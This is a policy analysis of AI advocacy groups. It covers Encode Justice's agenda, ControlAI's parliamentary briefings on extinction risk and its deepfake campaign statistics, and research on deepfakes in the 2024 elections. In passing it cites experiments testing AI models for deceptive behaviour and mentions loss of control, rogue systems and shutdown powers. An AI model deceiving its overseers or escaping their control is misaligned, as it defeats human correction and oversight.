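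| Sharing benefits and protecting the environment | 1 | Investment in health care and farming in emerging economies |
| War | 2 | A treaty against fully autonomous offensive weapons |
| The most capable models | 3 | A global authority, a research institute, national rules for developers |

Catastrophic risk thus accounts for three proposals, or five if the two on war are counted. The three are ambitious. Revanur and her colleagues wanted a global authority that could limit the spread of the most dangerous capabilities and monitor the movement of computing hardware, and an international research institute modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They also wanted national governments to track the training of foundation models, require evaluations of the most advanced ones and make developers liable for negligence.

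Even these three proposals addressed present harms. The authority would also protect privacy, and the institute would study fairness alongside alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The language on loss of control was milder than in the joint letter of 2023, with references to biological weapons, "rogue systems" and shrinking human control but none to extinction.

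The youth advocates' position on deepfakes was close to that of the February 2024 open letter, which Revanur had signed. They wrote that companies should limit the spread of deepfakes and "be held responsible if preventive measures are easily bypassed". But their demands differed from those of ControlAI and the open letter. They asked for an election-specific rule on political advertising, which the letter did not. They wanted regulators to protect free speech and online anonymity, and companies to be responsible for labelling. They did not ask for criminal penalties for people who make deepfakes.

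Accountability appears in four of the agenda's five parts. Victims of biased systems should be able to sue, deepfake companies should answer for weak safeguards, somebody must be responsible when an autonomous weapon misfires, and careless developers of foundation models should be liable. The part on jobs is the exception, and it shows a limit of the view that present and future harms are one cause. An employer who replaces staff with a lawful, well-tested system has not escaped responsibility for anything. The agenda's remedies for job losses were retraining and income support, which no liability law would provide. Deepfakes and the misuse of powerful models have more in common with each other than either has with unemployment.

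Another argument for treating the harms together does not depend on a shared cause. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, a 2022 position paper, argues that the social and political effects of existing systems could make other existential risks worse, even if nobody ever builds an uncontrollable AI. If so, someone worried about human survival would have a direct reason to care about disinformation. The paper proposes possible mechanisms but leaves their likelihood to later research, so it does not indicate how strong the connection is.

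The agenda's signatories came from both sides of the field. They included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, as well as Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, and Maya Wiley, who leads a coalition of American civil rights organisations. These people rarely signed the same appeals, although this one had 22 proposals, so each of them could find something to support.

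### What the group worked on afterwards

Encode Justice already belonged to the coalition for a ban on deepfakes when it published the agenda. In June 2024 its policy director, Adam Billen, told Quach (2024), in *What Gen Z wants from AI policymakers*, that deepfakes and disinformation were the AI problems young people felt most directly. He considered watermarks on AI output and disclosure in political advertising the most achievable items on the agenda, and on disclosure he saw some movement in Congress on an election bill from Senator Amy Klobuchar. Revanur said the global authority would be one of the hardest items to achieve and expected it to take years.

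So Encode Justice expected much the same order of progress as Leahy, with deepfakes and elections first and control of the most powerful systems later. But Encode Justice had stated its whole list of goals in public, so a legislator who helped with political advertising could look up what else it wanted.

Its legislative successes since then have mostly concerned frontier AI. Encode, as the group now calls itself, backed SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and then co-sponsored a successor, SB 53. According to Encode's *New open letter raises the pressure on OpenAI to answer key questions* and its other posts, SB 53 requires the few companies training the most powerful models to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations and to report major incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January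 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Encode also claims to have helped pass New York's RAISE Act, another transparency law for frontier companies, and Illinois SB 315, which requires outside auditors to examine those companies' safety practices.

Encode's staff changed along with its focus. By 2026 it employed professional policy advisers, among them a former director of a criminal justice task force on AI and a former biosecurity researcher. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, had worked at the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nathan Calvin*. In one sentence on its home page, Encode warns that AI can enable bioweapons, hurt children, erode liberty and escape human control, but that sentence omits algorithmic bias, the group's reason for existing in 2020.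 Encode is therefore good evidence that people who start with present harms can come to work on catastrophic ones, but it is less clear that they keep giving both equal effort. New staff and partners from AI safety may explain the shift just as well as any logical connection between the harms.

The two causes overlapped most clearly in opposing federal preemption, a proposal for Congress to override state AI laws. This could remove state protections against deepfakes and chatbots that harm children, along with the new frontier AI laws. Encode and the Young People's Alliance, another youth advocacy group, led a coalition against it with Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, and the child advocates Fairplay. Billen argued that victims had relied on the states for what little protection they had. Because preemption threatened both kinds of law, the two causes could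 oppose it together without either giving anything up.

Other youth organisations have also linked present and future harms, though less is known about how far they have gone. The Young People's Alliance and Design It For Us, a youth coalition for safer online platforms, both signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which called for both child protection and a prohibition on superintelligence. Signing a broad declaration is a small commitment, much less substantial than Encode's record, and does not establish that catastrophic risk has become a regular part of either group's work.

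### Does worry about one harm reduce worry about another?

If people can only worry so much about AI, a campaign that raises concern about extinction might lower concern about deepfakes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments in 2024, which they reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

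Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with short introductions, about extinction, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not distort the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

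The table shows the effect of reading extinction headlines. The p-values in brackets are corrected for testing many hypotheses, and results with a value below 0.05 are usually called statistically significant.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
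| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Extinction headlines made participants think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently change views of immediate harms, which participants continued to rate as more likely. Only one result suggested that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, a fall of 0.42 in the rated impact of those harms in May. It narrowly missed significance after correction, and the estimate from the larger June sample was slightly positive. The uncorrected p-value for June implies a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall as large as May's unlikely.

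This is good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction makes individuals care less about deepfakes. It does not settle whether talk of deepfakes affects concern about extinction, which is the question the 2024 campaigns raised. Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read about immediate harms, and that group could help answer the question, but the regressions in their article concern the extinction headlines. Someone who reads about fake pornography might become more suspicious of AI in general, or might conclude that fake pornography is what people mean by AI risk.

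The ratings also let participants express high concern about every harm at once, whereas a ranking would have made them choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in their first two studies, along with support for a petition, but their article concentrates on the three ratings. Participants also answered soon after reading a few headlines, a much briefer exposure than months of campaigning.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a later message test with 1,063 respondents, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argued that concern rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They thought extinction was harder to grasp, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. Their result supports leading with present harms, but it does not show that the resulting concern extends to loss of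 control. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which has since signed the 2026 declaration, so they have a stake in finding messages that work.

### Whether a combined agenda weakens both causes

People who work on present harms had their own reason to distrust a combined agenda. In The Verge's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, said industry figures used talk of superhuman AI to "position accountability right out into the future". She expected licensing to become a box-ticking exercise that spared companies real liability. Her objection applies to the licence that Encode Justice and its partner institute proposed, since a company could hold one and cite it as proof that it had dealt with bias. *Big bang, low bar* recounts a broader complaint from 2023,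 when *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about a future doomsday while AI posed risks in the present.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. For example, critics claim that extinction talk increases hype and investment, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and could also have caused the extinction talk. Even if warnings attracted money to AI, critics would still have to show that it came at the expense of work on present harms.

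People worried mainly about catastrophe could object that a government might adopt 17 of the 22 proposals, claim to have carried out most of the agenda, and leave the most dangerous models alone. Billen expected the easiest proposals to advance first.

In the 2023 joint letter, the group answered that AI governance is "not zero-sum" and called choosing between documented harms and future threats a "false choice". The LessWrong essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes the same position and cites Hoes and Gilardi in support. Revanur gave a more practical defence in a 2026 interview with Qureshi. When nobody knows which efforts will succeed, she said, "If you do everything, you will win." The introduction to the interview credits Encode's many experiments with major victories, including California's frontier AI safety bill.

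Public opinion may well work that way, but organisations have limited budgets. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's study is evidence against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A critical Washington Examiner article, *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*, found from public records that Encode and a second group had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March 2026, mostly to advance one bill on AI companies' safety plans. That money was then unavailable for work on deepfakes or biased algorithms.

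## The case for speaking directly about extinction

While Encode was adding frontier AI to a long list of harms, ControlAI stopped campaigning on deepfakes and began telling legislators at their first meeting that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Gabriel Alfour defended the change in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, published in February 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety debate. Alfour devised ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan, under which its staff try to tell everyone with a role in democratic decisions about the danger and then ask each of them to act.

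Alfour believes the obstacle for campaigners is that most legislators have never heard the argument about extinction. Many campaigners instead assume that legislators would find the subject too strange to discuss, so they worry about respectability and the Overton window, the range of opinions that people consider acceptable in public. He divides the work into getting attention, giving information, persuading and securing action, and he calls persuasion the easiest step because people already want to stay alive. Policy experts had warned ControlAI that politicians could not hear about extinction or binding regulation, and some advised it to work on "current issues" instead. "They were wrong," he wrote, noting that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British legislators and that 112 now supported its campaign.

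He also made a moral argument, writing in the comments that anyone who believes in extinction risk and works on AI policy is being dishonest if they do not make that belief abundantly clear. He thought people who shared this concern had kept quiet because others told them that honesty would fail.

If the experts predicted that no legislator would sign a statement about extinction, Alfour has proved them wrong. But whether speaking directly about extinction works better than starting with current issues depends on how much the signatures matter and how quickly the earlier campaign collected signatures.

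### From cold email to amendment

García Martínez (2025), a policy adviser at ControlAI, described the method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She briefed more than 70 members of the British parliaments and assemblies between late 2024 and mid-May 2025.

She first approached politicians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow and reached few people. Cold emails to the rest worked better than she expected. She followed up repeatedly with those who did not reply, and nobody got angry. At the end of a meeting, she tried to ask which colleagues might also be interested.

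Two ControlAI staff usually gave each briefing, which lasted about 45 minutes. Four in five of the politicians knew AI mainly from occasional use of tools like ChatGPT. García Martínez found that if she asserted an extinction risk, they would ask her to prove it, so she handed them the 2023 statement organised by the Center for AI Safety and let them read the names of the scientists and company heads who had signed it. Then she explained that developers train AI systems rather than writing them line by line, and so do not fully understand them. She cited experiments by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must prove them safe first. She also brought press cuttings and a YouGov poll in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

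Present harms also came up in these conversations. The damage done by social media had convinced some politicians that governments should think ahead. Others concluded that if nobody could get videos of suicides off the internet, nobody could control something as powerful as advanced AI. She answered that this was the reason to act before a technology is released. The second reaction shows how a visible failure to deal with a present harm can discourage legislators from attempting anything larger.

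ControlAI then asked the politician to sign a public statement of three short paragraphs. It notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It also warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI, but it does not call for a ban on superintelligence. Signatories therefore endorse regulation and the security warning, while the statement only reports other people's views on extinction.

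ControlAI credits its campaign with two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. On 18 March the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let a minister order a data centre or AI system to be shut down in an emergency that threatened large-scale harm, and would require a report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored the amendment. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

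### What 125 signatures are worth

ControlAI claimed in its *2025 Impact report* that it had briefed more than 200 parliamentarians across several countries and had over 110 British supporters. Andrea Miotti (2026) published excerpts in March, and wrote that about half of the British legislators ControlAI briefed went on to support it and that the organisation had fewer than 15 staff.

The most detailed account of the British work is by lgonza (2026), written with another member of Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that collaborates with ControlAI. By 5 May 2026, sixteen months after outreach began, the statement had 125 signatories. Of these, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were in the devolved legislatures. About three ControlAI staff worked directly on the parliamentary campaign, and they had held more than 160 meetings, including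 one with the Prime Minister's office.

The reported conversion rate of 48.5% covers only politicians who met ControlAI before deciding to support it, and leaves out anyone who signed by email or before the meeting began. If there were about 160 such meetings, they produced around 78 signatures, so the other 47 or so, more than a third of the total, came without a briefing. This suggests that some politicians needed very little information or persuasion. A year earlier, García Martínez had reported a lower rate of one in three. The rate may have risen because the pitch improved, because some politicians signed months after their meeting, or because ControlAI changed how it counted.

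To judge whether 125 was a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared the campaign with eight others.

| Campaign | Support gathered | Time | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 3–5 |
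| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 signatories | About 3 years | 0.5–2, informally |
| Results UK (anti-poverty) | Over 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years | 6–8 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | 1–3 |
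| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | Unknown |

They concluded that ControlAI's recruitment speed was "at or near the top" of the group, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. They also concluded that giving it more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk. They declared an obvious potential conflict of interest. Some ControlAI staff founded and belong to Torchbearer Community, ControlAI commented on the draft, and much of the data came from ControlAI itself.

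The two authors also acknowledged that the campaigns took place in different political climates and asked for very different commitments, from adding a name to a motion to backing a particular bill. Two of the eight campaigns did not recruit parliamentarians. Counting only MPs changes the ranking a good deal. ControlAI won the support of about 47 MPs in sixteen months and Zero Hour won 192 in five and a half years, which both come to about 35 a year. The People's Pledge won 87 in one year. ControlAI's lead over Zero Hour comes from peers and devolved members, who have less say over British law. ControlAI deserves credit for novelty, since Parliament had already adopted a net zero target when Zero Hour began, while almost no legislator anywhere had signed a warning about extinction from AI before ControlAI's campaign.

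lgonza and the co-author left out the most useful comparison, ControlAI's own deepfake campaign. By ControlAI's own dates and count, that campaign gained roughly nine endorsements a month, against about eight for the later statement. It won the support of about 40 MPs in seven months, twice the later statement's rate. Deepfakes were an easier subject, supporters could endorse by email, and nobody has published how many staff worked on the campaign. Even so, Alfour cannot use the number of signatures to show that speaking plainly recruits faster. His better argument is that people who sign the later statement have already heard about the real concern, so nobody has to lead them from one subject to another.

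Commenters on his essay doubted that the signatures meant much. David, who wrote the longest criticism, counted 35 MPs among the 112 signatories and noted that a motion about AI chatbots had recently attracted 33. He looked up what five randomly chosen signatories had said about AI. Ben Lake had given a speech on superintelligence, but for the other four David found either nothing or remarks on deepfakes, sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, or data centres' effect on the climate. He would have been impressed by MPs who made AI takeover one of their main causes. Another reader argued that signing a vague statement takes little commitment, whereas passing a law that costs companies a great deal of money requires legislators who share the underlying view. Alfour replied that he wanted a series of increasingly difficult public actions, with a signature as an early step. The head of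 CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation that also does public awareness work, was impressed by the result.

The campaign also concentrated on backbenchers. According to lgonza and a co-author, ministers held at least 530 recorded AI-related meetings with companies or other supporters of the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The pair presented this as a measure of the opposition ControlAI faced. It is also a reason not to expect the signatures alone to produce much legislation, since ministers largely decide which bills get parliamentary time.

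### The argument over honesty

David also wrote that focusing on current issues often leads people into "scaremongering in a kind of dishonest way", and that he was glad ControlAI had stopped focusing on deepfakes. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the deepfake campaign misleading and said it greatly exaggerated the problem, with "extremely cherry-picked statistics" and no real arguments. He guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith and had mostly wanted to slow AI down. He thought that if AI posed no extinction risk, regulating it substantially because of deepfakes would plainly not be worth it.

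Alfour denied that ControlAI had run misleading campaigns. He told David that the passage under discussion was about not running more campaigns like the one on deepfakes. In reply to Habryka he quoted the campaign page, which ControlAI had written for the public and not for LessWrong readers, and restated its arguments:

- Deepfakes make identity theft and scams far easier.
- People use them to make pornography of others without consent, which most people find abhorrent and would treat as a moral priority, especially if they had never heard of extinction risk.
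- They are so easy to make that they will be everywhere once public models can produce them.
- Private individuals are vulnerable as well as famous ones.

Alfour said the page contained more arguments and the policy report contained the full case. He asked how serious Habryka thought ControlAI believed deepfakes to be, and which words on the page had claimed more than that. If there was no large gap, Alfour argued, Habryka simply disliked the campaign. He invited Habryka to set out the cost-benefit case, adding that it might have been better to do so while the campaign was running.

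Habryka was wrong that ControlAI made no arguments, since Miotti and Wasil's paper consists of little else. The statistics are harder to defend.

### Checking the statistics

In January 2024, *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* stated that "deepfake fraud increased by 3000%" between 2022 and 2023. The figure comes from a press release by the identity-checking firm Onfido (2023), which reported 31 times as many deepfakes as the year before and launched a "Fraud Lab" on the same day. Onfido counted attempts to pass identity checks, whether or not they succeeded, in data from its own clients between September 2022 and September 2023. It did not publish the number of deepfakes or an estimate of the money lost to them.

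The 3,000% increase probably started from a very low number. Entrust, Onfido's new owner, wrote in *Identity in the Age of Deepfakes* (2025) that Onfido had seen its first deepfake attempt only in 2021. The campaign page did not show whether cases had risen from 10 to 310 or from 10,000 to 310,000, both of which are increases of 3,000%. Most fraud was also simpler than the word "deepfake" suggests. More than 80% of attacks on Onfido's video checks consisted of filming a screen. According to TNW's *Deepfake fraud attempts are up 3000% in 2023* (2023), the most common tools were face-swapping apps, whose basic versions crudely paste one face over another. Some of these fakes might be too crude to meet ControlAI's definition of a deepfake.

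Sumsub, another identity-checking company, found a tenfold increase over the same two years, according to ASIS International's *Cryptocurrency Industry is Targeted Most in Deepfake Frauds* (2024). Both firms sell fraud protection, and their estimates differ by a factor of three. ControlAI used the larger one and dropped the word "attempts", which was in TNW's headline. Which?, a consumer organisation that was also campaigning against scams, kept the word when it repeated the figure in *Scam alert*.

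The claim that sexual deepfakes rose by over 400% in a year is also at the high end. *Exponential Deepfake Porn is Out of Control And a Huge Security Risk* (Sjouwerman, 2023) summarised a study given to WIRED magazine that found 113,000 new videos on the most popular sites in the first nine months of 2023, a 54% increase. If that increase is over the whole of 2022, uploads were on course to roughly double in a year. The two figures may measure different things, but a campaigner who knew of both should have mentioned the lower one or explained the difference.

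The evidence that most deepfake videos were sexual is stronger, although it too has an unusual source. Euronews (2023) traced the 98% figure to analysts at a website about identity fraud protection, who examined 95,820 videos, 85 online channels and more than 100 websites linked to making deepfakes. Searching such websites may overstate the share of pornography, but probably not by enough to overturn the finding.

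Habryka's charge of cherry-picking is therefore fair for the campaign's claims about fraud and partly fair for its claims about the growth of sexual deepfakes. It does not affect the campaign's central point, that people were using these tools on a large scale to make pornography of women who had not consented, so a reader could accept the corrected figures and still want a ban.

### What the campaigners said about their motives

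In his replies, Alfour did not directly address the guess that ControlAI had campaigned mainly to slow AI down. In his essay, he gives a different reason for its early short campaigns, which he says it ran "to get things going funding-wise". He adds that they covered extinction "but also many other things", and that ControlAI afterwards raised money for a long campaign on superintelligence.

Anyone who read Leahy's interview or followed up Miotti and Wasil's references could have discovered the larger worry about extinction at the time. But the January post, the politicians' statement and ControlAI's public campaign page all left it out. The campaign page referred only to keeping "humanity in control of deepfakes".

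A person can believe both that AI may kill everyone and that people should not be able to make deepfake pornography of their neighbours, so the campaigners' mixed motives did not amount to bad faith. The politicians who endorsed a ban on deepfakes were also endorsing what the text said. But the campaign left out its sponsors' hope of extending supply-chain liability to all advanced AI, which legislators would have wanted to know when deciding how broad that liability should be. The campaign fell short of Alfour's standard that people who believe in extinction risk should make that belief abundantly clear. García Martínez now advises campaigners not to conceal it from parliamentarians, who "deserve to hear the truth".

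### Did the earlier route fail?

According to Alfour's history of ControlAI, the group raised its money after the short campaigns and then tried "traditional methods" on superintelligence. It could not tell how much those methods contributed, and only then turned to the Direct Institutional Plan. The history does not describe the deepfakes campaign as a failure that ControlAI replaced with plain speaking. If the early campaigns were meant to establish ControlAI and attract donors, they may well have succeeded, although Alfour does not say that donors gave because of them.

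A direct approach had also become easier because ControlAI now had material it lacked in January 2024. The superintelligence statement begins with "Nobel Prize winners", and two of the best-known signatories of the 2023 warning, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, won their prizes in October 2024. Its signatories ask the government to keep a promise on binding regulation from Labour's June 2024 manifesto, which was published as the deepfake campaign was ending. García Martínez relied on Apollo Research's experiments from December 2024 and on a speech in early 2025 in which Britain's technology secretary called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic".

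Other groups changed course too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that safety organisations, after a decade of cultivating experts and officials, were paying online video makers to reach the public. ControlAI's own channel had received about 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid for received 1.6 million. The newspaper linked the opportunity to reach the public to a recent surge of anger at AI companies among both conservatives and progressives. ControlAI, whose Washington work Leahy leads, says it has told over 100 members of Congress and staff about extinction risk since mid-2025. This is less of a reversal for Leahy than it looks, since he had called for a compute cap alongside the deepfake law.

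Canada offers the best evidence that a campaign on superintelligence does not need deepfakes first. One ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers there in about nine months, according to lgonza, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. ControlAI's record of its deepfake campaign lists no work in Canada. But the Canadian meetings took place in 2025 and 2026, after the new evidence and endorsements, so they cannot show how the same pitch would have gone in early 2024. Nobody made this pitch to British legislators on that scale then. The claim that ControlAI began its later outreach with no parliamentary contacts is also hard to reconcile with the 64 politicians who had already endorsed it.

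Some people still advise starting with current issues. Seismic found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below lost jobs and damaged relationships. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that campaigners should work with the resentments people already have. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that people who talk about these resentments may still "believe in Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. A legislator with 45 minutes and a briefing paper can hear the whole argument about extinction, but a voter scrolling through videos may not stay for it. ControlAI's British results are therefore good evidence about legislators but provide little evidence about voters.

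## Did deepfakes disrupt the 2024 elections, and was a ban the right answer?

Election interference was the only harm that ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute expected from deepfakes by a specific date. Anyone could check the warning after the elections, and a group whose first warning proves right will find it easier to get people to listen to its next one.

ControlAI was still warning about deepfakes a month before Britain's general election of 4 July 2024. In *Warning to UK politicians over risk of audio deepfakes*, Cohen (2024) described how Mike Narouei of ControlAI recorded her talking about her breakfast for 15 seconds, then used free software to make a clone of her voice read out a sentence about the danger to democracy. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told her that targeted audio was probably the biggest threat at the time because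 it was "disturbingly easy" to make. But he also saw a risk in hyping deepfakes, which had not yet caused mass electoral damage, and he doubted that any law would solve the problem. He preferred the American approach of 2020, when well-informed people throughout the electoral system watched for trouble.

### What researchers counted

In May 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reported AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections that had taken place since January 2023 or were due in 2024, according to Think Digital Partners' *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (2024). Some of the 112 had not happened yet, so 17% is too low a rate for those that had, and the count is not a total for 2024. TechInformed reported the figure as if all 112 countries had voted.

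In June and July the institute followed the European Parliament, French and British elections. It confirmed 16 pieces of AI disinformation or deepfakes that went viral during the British campaign and 11 during the other two, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). It concluded that they had not meaningfully affected any of the results.

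Stockwell gave a parliamentary committee two reasons for this in January 2025 (*Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*). Voters saw far less misleading material made with AI than false statements by politicians and influencers. And the people who watched deepfakes often already agreed with them, so the fakes hardened partisan opinion without swaying the undecided. The institute's researchers wrote in The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024) that most of the viral fakes came from members of the public. A Russian-linked operation called CopyCop used chatbots to rewrite real news stories and published the results, but it left the prompts in many of them and they attracted few readers.

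Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* reports that the institute found far more viral AI disinformation in the American presidential campaign, though still a moderate amount. According to DIGIT, the institute found no measurable effect on the result. In PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that AI did not drive two of the main falsehoods of the final weeks, the invented stories about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

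The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland, searched much more widely, looking through the world's media for every reported political use of generative AI in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) lists 215 incidents across four-fifths of the countries, or about five for each country that had any. Candidates and parties produced a quarter of them and foreign actors a fifth, while 46% had no identified source. IPIE recorded 69% as having a harmful role, based on how media reports portrayed each incident. It acknowledged in its press release (IPIE, 2025) that the effect of AI on any particular election remains difficult to measure.

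In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton University computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's list of known uses of AI to make political content around the 2024 elections. They counted a case as deceptive if someone had faked a candidate saying something, but not if a chatbot had answered a voter's question wrongly or a candidate had openly used AI to translate a speech. They found no deceptive intent in 39 cases. Another four were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which left 35 attempts to deceive people about politics.

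For each deceptive case, they then estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. Their estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video on the list turned out to use a hired actor and no AI. Kapoor and Narayanan also cited the News Literacy Project, which found seven times as many "cheap fakes", made by ordinary editing or staging, as AI fakes among known falsehoods about the American election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one.

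| Who counted | Period | What counted as a case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Institute, in Think Digital Partners | Elections from January 2023 to the end of 2024, as known in May 2024 | An election with any example of AI-enabled interference | 19 of 112 |
| Turing Institute, in IET | June and July 2024 | A confirmed AI fake or piece of AI disinformation that went viral | 16 in Britain, 11 in the EU and French elections |
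| IPIE | National elections of 2024 in 50 countries | Any reported political use of generative AI | 215 |
| WIRED's list, reviewed by Kapoor and Narayanan | Elections of 2024 worldwide | A known use of AI to make political content | 78, half without deceptive intent |

These results conflict less than they seem to. An election with thirty fakes adds one to the first total and thirty to the third. WIRED's journalists listed only cases where they were highly certain that someone had used generative AI, and *AI Election Project Methodology and Submission Information* calls the list "almost certainly an undercount". The German Marshall Fund, an American foundation, started its own list in September 2023 and reached 133. How hard people looked also mattered. The institute's 16 British cases are three times IPIE's average for an affected country, even though the institute counted only those that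 went viral. Britain may have had unusually many fakes, but researchers who study one campaign closely will also find fakes that a search of the world's media misses.

Kapoor and Narayanan's 50% and IPIE's 69% measure different things. A chatbot that gives voters wrong information involves no intent to deceive, but a newspaper would report it as harmful. Journalists are also more likely to write about a malicious fake than a translated leaflet, which probably raises IPIE's share. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* describes all 215 of IPIE's incidents as deepfake disinformation, although they included candidates using AI to inform and engage voters.

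All these researchers depended on someone noticing a case and making it public. Campaigns have little reason to reveal their use of AI, and DGAP's *AI Democracy Initiative*, a German study of six countries, lists this as one of its central challenges. The researchers would also miss a cloned voice that called a few hundred pensioners, or a clip that stayed inside private message groups. Cases in local races are especially easy to miss because fewer fact-checkers watch them, and Stockwell argued that voters in these races may be more open-minded about the candidates.

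Even a perfect list of deepfakes would not show whether any of them changed votes. For the Biden call in New Hampshire, researchers would need to know who listened, who believed it, and who stayed at home because of it. Martin had only "anecdotal evidence" that it tricked some people. The finding of "no conclusive evidence" of an effect is therefore good grounds for rejecting the idea that deepfakes swung national elections in 2024, but it does not rule out a small effect in a close contest.

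### Harms that do not depend on the result

Researchers at the Turing Institute thought that AI had done damage without changing who won. Some British voters could not tell whether election material was authentic, and Stockwell expected this to make accurate information harder to recognise. His evidence is online comments, which show that some people were confused but not how many, or whether the confusion lasted. CIVICUS (2025), a global alliance of civil society groups, agreed that the "deepfake election" had not arrived but wrote that public trust was still eroding. It attributed this to the combination of cheap fakes, AI fakes and the platforms' algorithms, so it is unknown how much deepfakes contributed.

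The warnings may also have lowered trust. After the British vote, rumours spread that a Reform UK candidate did not exist, because his profile picture looked AI-edited. He was real, and received online abuse. Stockwell blamed "persistent overspeculation and hyperbole" about AI for creating the conditions for such theories. The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy—Yet* makes the same complaint and refers to emerging research in which alarm about deepfakes undermined people's faith in election outcomes. If that research is right, campaigners who used elections to publicise deepfakes contributed a little to the harm they feared, as did many journalists and ministers.

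The evidence is stronger on sexual deepfakes of women in politics. Shortly before the British election, Channel 4 News found deepfake pornography of prominent female politicians, several of whom said it had distressed them or made them feel sick. This harm did not depend on how people voted, and the campaigns' proposals fitted this abuse best. Stockwell also feared that women would become less willing to stand for office, but he gave no figures on candidates who had withdrawn or decided not to run.

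People who still feared a decisive fake usually pointed to Slovakia. Just before its parliamentary election of September 2023, an audio clip circulated in which a candidate seemed to claim that he had rigged the vote. His pro-Russian opponent won. According to Taylor Wessing's *Who can you trust?*, the clip appeared during a legal silence on election news, when Meta's rules allowed it to remove faked video but not faked audio. Meta has since closed that gap. The Munich Security Conference considers the clip's effect on the result uncertain. The case shows that someone can time a fake so that journalists have no chance to answer it, but it is poor evidence that such a fake wins elections. It also happened before the campaigns began, so they cannot be credited with predicting it.

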